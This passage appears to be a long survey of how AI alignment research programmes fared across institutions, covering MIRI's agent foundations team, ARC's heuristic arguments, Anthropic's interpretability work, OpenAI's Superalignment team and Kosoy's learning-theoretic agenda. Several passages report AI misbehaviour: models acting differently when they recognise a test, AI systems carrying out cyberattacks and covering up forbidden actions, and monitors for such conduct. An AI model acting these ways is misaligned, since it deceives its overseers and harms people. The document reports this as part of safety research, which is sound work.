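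The arrangement ended because MIRI's leaders thought too little time was left. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how long AI would take to match people across the board, and the median answer was nine years. The leaders thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment that soon. The public and politicians had also responded to warnings about extinction better than the leaders had expected, so MIRI's first aim became persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and said that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make humans more intelligent. A colleague published a dissent alongside the new strategy, arguing that in the longer run MIRI's advantage lay in research.

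In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI promised to keep supporting "various technical research programs". Two months later, MIRI (2024) praised the agent foundations team's "stellar work" but announced that the team would leave at the end of June and its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time.

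MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team but assigning it other questions. They had also considered making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with money reserved for its use, an arrangement they already had with AI Impacts, another research group. They rejected both options. One critic asked why an institute that wants a pause in AI would refuse to support the research that a pause is supposed to buy time for. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope for this line of work to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was good that the work existed.

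MIRI's single mission did not protect its agent foundations research, because staff and donors were loyal to the goal and the research was only a means to it. MIRI's leaders regarded this as a virtue, and wrote that the institute should drop an old strategy if it turned out to be wrong. Much of MIRI's money was also not tied to particular projects, so its leaders were free to try unusual ideas and to end them. At a university, a professor who lost faith in agent foundations could stop working on it, but could not have dismissed tenured colleagues who still believed in it.

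Even so, MIRI employed people to work on agent foundations for eleven years, slightly longer than research on assistance games has lasted at Berkeley so far. Evidently, a nonprofit can sustain a line of research for as long as a university can if its leaders believe in it.

### After MIRI

The team's members faced a loss of funding at once. In August 2024, Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month. Demski had lost much of the research time in the first half of the year to dealing with MIRI's decision, and later to applying for grants and jobs, but no grant had come through. Demski opened an account on Patreon, where readers can pay for someone's work directly, and planned to continue working on tiling agents, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised.

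A supporter of the team spent some weeks looking for a fiscal sponsor and advising its members on how to form an organisation. This effort led to the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only relatively small grants, so the researchers kept applying for money separately. The supporter said AFFINE would welcome someone who could make it a better home for the work.

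A team that leaves an institute may also find its old managers judging its grant applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises the donor Jaan Tallinn on grants, and twelve people evaluated applications for its 2025 round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, among them. This doesn't show that either of them marked AFFINE down, but with so few evaluators, the same opinion that ended a team's employment can easily affect its funding too.

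AFFINE has since moved into training. It held its first seminar near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* gives the main purpose as helping promising newcomers understand large parts of the problem in depth. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January, would like to add a longer fellowship, and eventually hopes to build a hub that creates and supports several research organisations. The seminars may produce people who take up agent foundations, but they don't replace the salaries that MIRI used to pay. Resolution might employ such researchers, since it lists agent foundations among its areas of interest and thinks some of the field's ideas could improve the training of current models.

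### Heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued its line of research after its founder left. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded ARC and set its agenda. In the spring of 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His job was to test leading models for capabilities that matter to national security, according to *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, a staff page from NIST, the government agency that housed the institute. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026.

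ARC works on *heuristic arguments*, which estimate a quantity by reasoning about how it arises, without a full proof. For example, a mathematician would guess that about half the numbers below a billion have an even number of prime factors, because nothing obvious favours even over odd. If the true share were far from half, the mathematician would look for a reason and, with enough effort, would probably find one. ARC is betting that whenever a neural network does something surprising, its structure likewise contains an explanation that a computer can find.

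The explanations would help with failures too rare to show up in testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an AI that causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring that just by running the system would take about $10^{18}$ trials, but someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, with about three million trials in all, and multiply the results.

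ARC wants such estimates to be *mechanistic*, a term it has not been able to define formally. Roughly, it means never assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs, researchers using ordinary sampling would conclude that it almost always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only those hundred cases until the network's structure gave researchers a reason to expect the same elsewhere. This caution is useful if the network might be an AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

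ARC's research continued while Christiano was in government. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile on the site of the research training programme MATS, lists Hilton, a mathematician who had worked at OpenAI, as ARC's executive director in those years. ARC published a paper on how heuristic estimates should change as new arguments arrive, and then a precise conjecture about when surprising behaviour must have an explanation. In 2025 it settled on a more concrete target, the *matching sampling principle*. If someone estimates a network's average output by running it on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs, the expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. The principle is that for any network there is a short explanation that lets a mechanistic method do at least as well in about the same time. ARC requires one explanation to serve for a whole family of randomly chosen questions,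 because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer. The ARC researcher who described the change, and who first came as an intern in 2022, wrote that progress in 2025 was the fastest since then.

The main result so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the total follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, the unit's average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, which can be calculated without running the network. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, does similar calculations layer by layer, tracking averages, spreads, correlations and departures from a bell curve.

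For a network $n$ units wide, sampling takes on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ steps to reach an error of about $\varepsilon$. ARC's best method takes about $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided the depth is fixed and the permitted error shrinks fast enough as the network widens. In tests on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The gain was larger for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in 100 million, there is a 99% chance that a million samples will contain no instance of it. When events were this rare relative to the computing budget, ARC's method sometimes estimated their probability to within 30%.

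However, these networks had random weights and were untrained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. The method also works poorly on deep networks, and it often takes longer than sampling on real hardware because ARC has not optimised the code. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, writes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of the kind trained networks pose, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

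David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, set out several doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In the discussion of it, people disputed whether any scoring rule could separate good explanations from bad ones, since the rule would have to determine when to store a fact and when to compress it into a general law. A defender answered that ordinary training raises the same puzzle. Nobody specifies whether a language model should memorise "apples fall down" and "pears fall down" or learn something about gravity, yet training produces a workable balance. This reply makes such a rule more plausible but does not provide one.

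In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Yudkowsky and Soares also came to think their theory at MIRI was unlikely to succeed, but they drew the opposite conclusion from Christiano, largely because they had a different alternative in mind. Christiano sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI, and regards ARC as the most promising single backup. MIRI's leaders thought campaigning for a halt was a better use of their institute.

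ARC had no such rival mission. Its other well-known project, testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, had become a separate nonprofit, METR, in 2023. So when Christiano left, ARC had little else to move people to, and it still had a leader who believed in heuristic arguments. This line of research also does not seem to have depended on keeping the same staff. The *Heuristic explanations* entry in Shallow Review's 2025 survey lists four people, and by September 2026 only one of them, Victor Lecomte, was among ARC's five full-time researchers.

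Christiano was only partly absent, though, and co-authored the paper on random networks that appeared in May 2026, three months before the formal return. ARC therefore shows that a line of research can continue after its founder steps down as director, but not that it can continue without the founder's involvement. Christiano has named ARC's agenda as the main focus for the next six months only, also advises the US government one day a week, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September.

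ARC is also making its problem easier for other people to work on. Winer describes giving one academic the case of transformers, the networks behind language models, and another a case from physics. A public contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes from ARC for better estimates on random networks with eight hidden layers, where existing methods are weak. Entrants may use AI systems as much as they like. The contest is possible because entries can be given a clear score, which agent foundations never had. A clear score should also make failure easier to recognise. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet is wrong, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

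### Whether the separation helped

The supporter who looked for a fiscal sponsor had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but dropped it after talking to the team. The supporter came to think that a separate group devoted to agent foundations would be healthier than a team inside an organisation that had no hope for the work. In a separate group, the researchers could raise their own money, control their own budget and set their own agendas. Another observer thought some funders might support the research while disagreeing with MIRI's politics.

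ARC's record supports the first half of this claim, since its line of research did well under leaders who believed in it. If the team had stayed, it would have depended on two sponsors who no longer expected results, so staying might only have delayed the end of the work.

But the researchers lost their salaries and the institute's administrative support at the same time as their sceptical employer. MIRI turned down fiscal sponsorship with reserved money, which could have given them most of the independence without that loss. Judging by AFFINE's small grants, the freedom to raise their own money has helped them little so far. The governance team that left Oxford in 2021 did much better, but it left as a group and became a separate organisation. In the weeks after MIRI's announcement, the agent foundations researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda. Some of their supporters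 thought they shouldn't force a common agenda, because individuals who follow their own ideas may do better theory. That may be true, but it meant each researcher had to persuade funders alone.

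## The case for AI companies

Researchers at AI companies don't have to persuade funders one by one, as MIRI's former agent foundations team had to. The companies offer the salaries and computing power that draw people away from universities, and they also have engineers who build tools for the researchers. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where the company's interpretability team publishes, lists one such tool in December 2021, Garcon, which is software for inspecting the inside of large models.

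AI companies have full access to their own models, the advantage that universities, nonprofits and grant-funded researchers find hardest to match. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts. As it processes text, it produces more numbers, called *activations*. People who pay to use a company's leading model normally see only its text output, so outside researchers need the company's consent to experiment on its weights or activations. They also need consent to retrain the model with one thing changed, or to examine it before release, when a bad finding could still delay the launch.

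*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, shows what such access makes possible. Its method starts with two extra copies of the model being studied. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which pushes the first copy to put real information into the description. Anthropic staff used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without stating this in its output. Outsiders could not have done this audit because they had no access to the unreleased model or its weights. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their code and trained versions for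 popular open models, so outsiders can use the method on those.

Several researchers say they joined or stayed at AI companies because of the work they could do there. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks interpretability researchers need to work with the largest models, according to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character, though he wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He left for a start-up about six months later, so such reasons evidently don't always keep researchers at a company.

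Much alignment research doesn't need this access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has as much reason as anyone to stress what companies offer, but in *The Urgency of Interpretability* he calls interpretability a natural fit for academics and independent researchers because many parts of it don't require huge computing resources. Access matters most for questions about a particular model that a company is about to release or has just released. The company most needs those questions answered soon, so the access that attracts researchers can also draw them towards the company's immediate problems.

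### Olah's programme, from circuits to circuit tracing

The best example of a company sustaining a line of research is *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations that neural networks perform. Olah began this work at Google Brain and continued it at OpenAI. In 2021 Olah, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and by Amodei's account they made interpretability central to the company's direction from the start.

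The early work studied networks that classify images. A network's *neurons* are units that each output a single number, and some responded to things a person would recognise, such as wheels. Olah and colleagues traced how neurons were connected. One that detected cars took input from wheel detectors and responded when wheels were in the lower part of the picture, below the car's body. They called a connected group like this a *circuit*. Their articles on circuits came out between March 2020 and April 2021, so the series was still running when its leader changed employer.

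At Anthropic, the team turned to language models. In December 2021 it published a mathematical framework for analyzing small ones. In March 2022 it published a study of *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

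But most neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The team explained this as *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of them. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Story So Far* gives a simplified example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With three neurons this gains nothing, but 512 neurons form 130,816 pairs. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once, because a cat on a chair would make all three neurons fire, and so would a cat eating bread. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so such confusion is only occasional and the network can still work. In September 2022 the team published a study of toy networks that were small enough for the researchers to work out fully how such mixtures arise.

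If superposition was the problem, researchers needed a way to undo the mixing. The team, like others at about the same time, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few items from a very long list of directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{chosen to minimise } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many directions at once. The resulting directions, called *features*, are often much easier to interpret than neurons. The team extracted them from a one-layer network in October 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. It found more than 30 million in Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also use features to change a model's behaviour.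 When the team strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

*Circuit tracing*, which the team published in March 2025, combines features with the original idea of circuits to follow how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". The team also found that a model writing verse can choose a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it.

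### The changes of 2026

The interpretability team had long worked towards fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, posted on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had already moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason Lindsey gives is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less dependable for catching problems, because newer models can solve more without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey also says that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating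 activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The team has also continued the older work. In *Circuits Updates* in June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool for finding worrying behaviour, but said they produce thousands to millions of feature activations even for a short transcript. To reduce that number, they averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before looking for features. Using the averaged features, an AI judge could pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features. However, it preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole turn in 77% of comparisons.

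Researchers are also still publishing papers on the more ambitious aim. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the hope that people could one day read a network as they read a computer program. One obstacle is that some connections between features look meaningful in the weights but are useless or even harmful side effects of superposition. In a one-layer network, Turner and colleagues scored connections by how much they changed the output and whether the change helped. The network is far smaller than anything Anthropic sells, and the study is hard to justify by its effect on safety within 18 months.

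In November 2026, Anthropic also published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which returns to studying single neurons and looks at what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open model from Meta is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

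The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The project came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and appeared on the company's alignment blog, so it doesn't show that the interpretability team as a whole has gone back to neurons.

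Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from an autoencoder, and traced circuits through those neurons. Nick Cammarata, who wrote the first circuits articles with Olah and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had put the interpretable share at about 1.7% by its most generous measure. Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition. He and Olah had thought that an image network was storing a car feature among dog neurons for later neurons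 to recover, but he now says that no later neuron uses that combination. A technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain concisely.

If Cammarata is right, a good part of the field spent several years working around superposition, which was a much smaller obstacle than it seemed. The dispute isn't settled, since Turner and colleagues were still treating superposition as a basic difficulty in August. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

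### One line or several

The interpretability programme has worked on the same problem since 2020, and up to 2025 each step built on the one before. Superposition explained why the original method stalled on language models, sparse features were a response to superposition, and circuit tracing applied the 2020 idea to features. It seems fair to call this one research line. The neuron studies also belong to it, since they return to its first approach with better tools. One of these tools is the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The interpretability team introduced it earlier in 2026, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) have since improved it.

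The method that turns activations into text is harder to classify, but it is better regarded as a second line of research alongside the first. It has the same purpose and some of the same staff, but it doesn't need features or circuits, and someone could have invented it without the earlier papers. The 2025 agenda review divides the work differently, listing Olah under *Reverse engineering* and Lindsey under *Sparse Coding*.

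Counted this way, the original line of research has lasted more than six years and still produces results, but it is no longer its team's main focus. A university professor in Olah's position could have kept most of a group on the original aim. At Anthropic, the team has kept its name, staff and budget, but the long-term work now competes with monitoring for people's time.

Olah's position as a co-founder may also have protected the programme. Few alignment researchers help decide a company's purpose, so a company that hires one for an existing team may not be as patient. Even a founder's support can fail, as it did at OpenAI.

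### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of the company, led it with Jan Leike. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it with a great deal of computing power to do much of the remaining work.

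OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over the four years. This was a large commitment, but the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power tripled, the team's share would fall below 7%. The announcement also gave the team no way to enforce the promise. A university can put the terms of an endowment in a contract, but a team inside a company has to ask the managers who made the promise to keep it.

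The team's best-known result appeared that December in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper addressed a weakness of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is that people will not be able to reliably judge the work of a system far more capable than they are. Nobody had such a system to experiment on, so the team used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the superhuman system.

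They first trained the weak model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled a fresh set of questions, making many mistakes, and they trained the strong model on those labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

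$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

In an invented example, a weak model scores 60%, a strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the same strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 75%. Training on the weak labels therefore recovers half of the 30-point gap. A strong model that copied all the weak model's mistakes would score 60% and recover none of it.

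On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-4 had probably learned most of what it needed from its general training already, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do. At the widest gap between supervisor and student, changing the training to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when the labels disagreed raised the recovered share from about a quarter to nearly 80%. On the task closest to real alignment training, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the strong models usually recovered only about 10%.

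Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways the experiment may be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may be able to imitate human mistakes very easily, while GPT-4 had no comparable training on a small model's mistakes. GPT-4's training data also included examples of people doing similar tasks, but no such examples will exist for tasks beyond human ability.

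The experiment is good evidence for the argument from access, since in 2023 only OpenAI and those it allowed could retrain GPT-4 this way. OpenAI also released code for running similar experiments on open models and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems.

By then the team's position had weakened. In November 2023 Sutskever, as a board member, had voted to dismiss Altman, then regretted it and called for his return. Altman was back within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and had seen safety give way to "shiny products". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team, a little over ten months after announcing it. The company told Bloomberg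 it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. Fortune reported a few days later, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

OpenAI continued doing alignment research. In the 2025 agenda review, Arb Research lists an alignment team there and groups for interpretability, safety oversight and robustness, but notes that Superalignment has no named successor.

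Weak-to-strong research continued at Anthropic. Leike joined the company within two weeks of leaving OpenAI, to lead a team on automated alignment research, weak-to-strong generalisation, and the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers. In 2025 Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns and Leike, published *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which removes the weak supervisor. Their method searches for labels that are consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On three standard tasks it matched training on correct labels. University researchers also studied the subject. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simplified setting that the strong model improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with the supervisor's labels.

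Superalignment therefore clearly failed by the measure of team survival but did fairly well by the other two. When OpenAI ended the team, the main loss was the promised scale of the work. Later work used the team's idea and some of its people, but nobody carried out the four-year programme with a fifth of a leading company's computing power.

### OpenAI's other dissolved teams

OpenAI has since closed two smaller groups. One, the AGI Readiness team, advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for much more capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving, and CNBC reported the next day that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its members elsewhere in the company. Brundage wanted to work on AI policy with more independence and fewer limits on publishing.

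OpenAI set up the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, to explain and promote the company's stated mission to staff and the public. In February 2026 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team after about 17 months, reassigned its members and made Achiam "chief futurist".

These closures are weaker evidence about research than Superalignment's, though they are often listed together. AGI Readiness worked mainly on policy, and Mission Alignment, despite its name, was not a technical alignment team. The closures still show how easily a company can reorganise a group whose work its products don't depend on. Seeing how soon a team with a prominent purpose could disappear may also have made other employees less willing to start slow projects.

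### Whether company research narrows

The recent changes at Anthropic fit the complaint from Resolution's founders that safety research inside companies covers too few approaches. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. It explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved in the same direction within about two years, for overlapping reasons.

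The "too few" claim is harder to support. The DeepMind work that Arb Research lists for 2025 covers a fair range of subjects, including tests of whether models can act stealthily, studies of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, a training method to stop models from pursuing rewards through long hidden strategies, and another to make them less prone to flattery. Most of it is experimental, as Resolution's founders say, and suited to models that already exist. But the reviews tend to miss exploratory work, so DeepMind may also be doing some early theory that they don't list.

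In the best reply from the companies' side, Lindsey's post argues that models now misbehave in ways people once only predicted, so researchers can investigate real cases, and a company that deploys such models has a duty to do so. These failures also give researchers something to check their methods against, which interpretability lacked for years. In 2025 Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, a deadline that makes it hard for a team to work only on one-layer networks.

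This is a good reason for any one company to put urgent work first, though accepting it means accepting most of what the critics say. If every company does the same, the slower work has to be done elsewhere. Interpretability research already takes place in several kinds of organisation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from more than a dozen organisations, among them Harvard, MIT, Northeastern University, the nonprofits Apollo Research and FAR AI, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 2025 review estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on reverse-engineering. Many of them can continue on open models whatever Anthropic decides. Research that depends on a company's unreleased models could not move so easily.

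## The case for independent grants

A researcher who works with pen and paper can work outside a company because they don't need its models. The main expense in mathematical alignment research is one person's living costs, which a grant can cover directly. Between 2017 and 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the charity programme that ran it. Resolution wants three or four times that total to get started.

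Grants also give researchers unusual freedom. Nobody can reassign a grantee to monitoring the next model, and no manager can decide that a theory will arrive too late to matter, as MIRI's leaders did about agent foundations. If a funder refuses to renew a grant, the researcher can ask another and keep working on the same problem. Researchers can therefore pursue an idea that hardly anyone believes in, as long as one funder at a time believes in it. Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth have each worked on such an idea for years.

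### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy had spent more than 15 years in software engineering and had started working on alignment around 2016, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). She described her *learning-theoretic agenda* in 2018 and was still publishing on it in October 2026. It aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, good enough to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) compares such proofs to those in cryptography. They wouldn't give certainty, but they would reduce the question to whether their assumptions hold. For example, a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone whose password is easy to guess.

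The agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. An agent that a computer could run has to consider a much smaller set of environments, and the real world will probably not be among them, a problem learning theorists call *nonrealizability*. The presence of other agents makes this problem worse, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither ever finishes.

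Kosoy and Alex Appel's answer is *infra-Bayesianism*, which they began publishing on in August 2020. It lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to something it is unsure of, but an infra-Bayesian agent can hold a *credal set*, a range of probability distributions. The agent then chooses the action whose lowest expected reward across that set is highest.

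*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with bets. Suppose a bet pays 100 if a hidden ball is red, and the agent knows only that the chance of red is between 40% and 70%. The agent will pay up to 40 for that bet and up to 30 for the opposite bet, because the chance of another colour could be as low as 30%. These prices add up to 70, whereas a Bayesian's would add up to 100. The difference of 30 reflects what the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't know. It would still pay 100 for both bets together, since one of them is certain to pay out.

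In 2021 Kosoy extended the framework to agents that do not assume a privileged place in the universe. The later papers are closer to mainstream learning theory. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) generalised the broadest existing theory of how quickly a learner can approach good decisions. Appel presented it at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory. The result is also closely connected to Garrabrant's 2016 method for unproved mathematical claims. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studied learners that may give several possible answers at once.

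Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, asked whether a computer could carry out such learning in a reasonable time. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees what comes of it. In the robust version the true hypothesis only limits what each option can produce, and an adversary chooses within those limits every round. Let $V^*$ be the highest average reward that any option guarantees against every choice the adversary could make, and $r_t$ the reward in round $t$. The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

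$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

The 2024 paper showed that for a large class of these problems, regret over $T$ rounds need only grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A hundred times as many rounds means ten times the regret, or a tenth as much per round. But the learner might have needed more computation than is possible. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which an efficient learner does about as well. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for them unless P equals NP.

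In a simpler version of their method, the learner keeps a deliberately narrow estimate of what each option can produce and chooses the option with the best estimated worst case. If the results fall outside the estimate, the learner widens it. The learner therefore tries options that look too good and discovers that they are worse than estimated. It never has to learn about bad outcomes that the adversary could choose but doesn't.

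People outside Kosoy's group have started to use the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built by a team of fifteen from the research programme SPAR. In a test with uncertainty that nobody could sensibly put a probability on, the agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a very accurate predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to turn down an extra $1,000. So far the agent handles only small problems in which one choice does not affect the next.

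### Who paid for it, and who does it

The agenda has had at least eight funders, including MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the FTX Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery and Lightspeed Grants. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal by Kosoy, puts a year's spending at about $400,000 and lists five funding sources, including ARIA, a British government research agency. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit that employs Kosoy and does some of the group's administration, reports that money from ARIA, Britain's AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy will last until about the end of 2027.

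Kosoy had been a lone grantee, but by mid-2025 her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), had become a separate organisation. She was also a doctoral student at the Technion, an Israeli university. On her LessWrong profile, she describes her doctoral research and her work at CORAL as "one and the same". Several institutions have helped her, but she has continued to choose her own research subject.

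For most of its history, the agenda has depended on Kosoy and Appel. Soares had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme helps little. Kosoy disagreed, saying that the agenda had plenty of problems people could already work on in parallel. But hiring has been difficult. According to ALTER (2025), its first recruit for the agenda was less successful than it had hoped, and another, Gergely Szucs, left in 2025 for interests outside mathematics and alignment. Kosoy's undated appeal for money to fund a third researcher raised nothing. Vinayak Pathak has since joined, so CORAL would still have more than one person if Kosoy or Appel left, but it would probably lose much of its expertise.

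### Wentworth's natural abstractions

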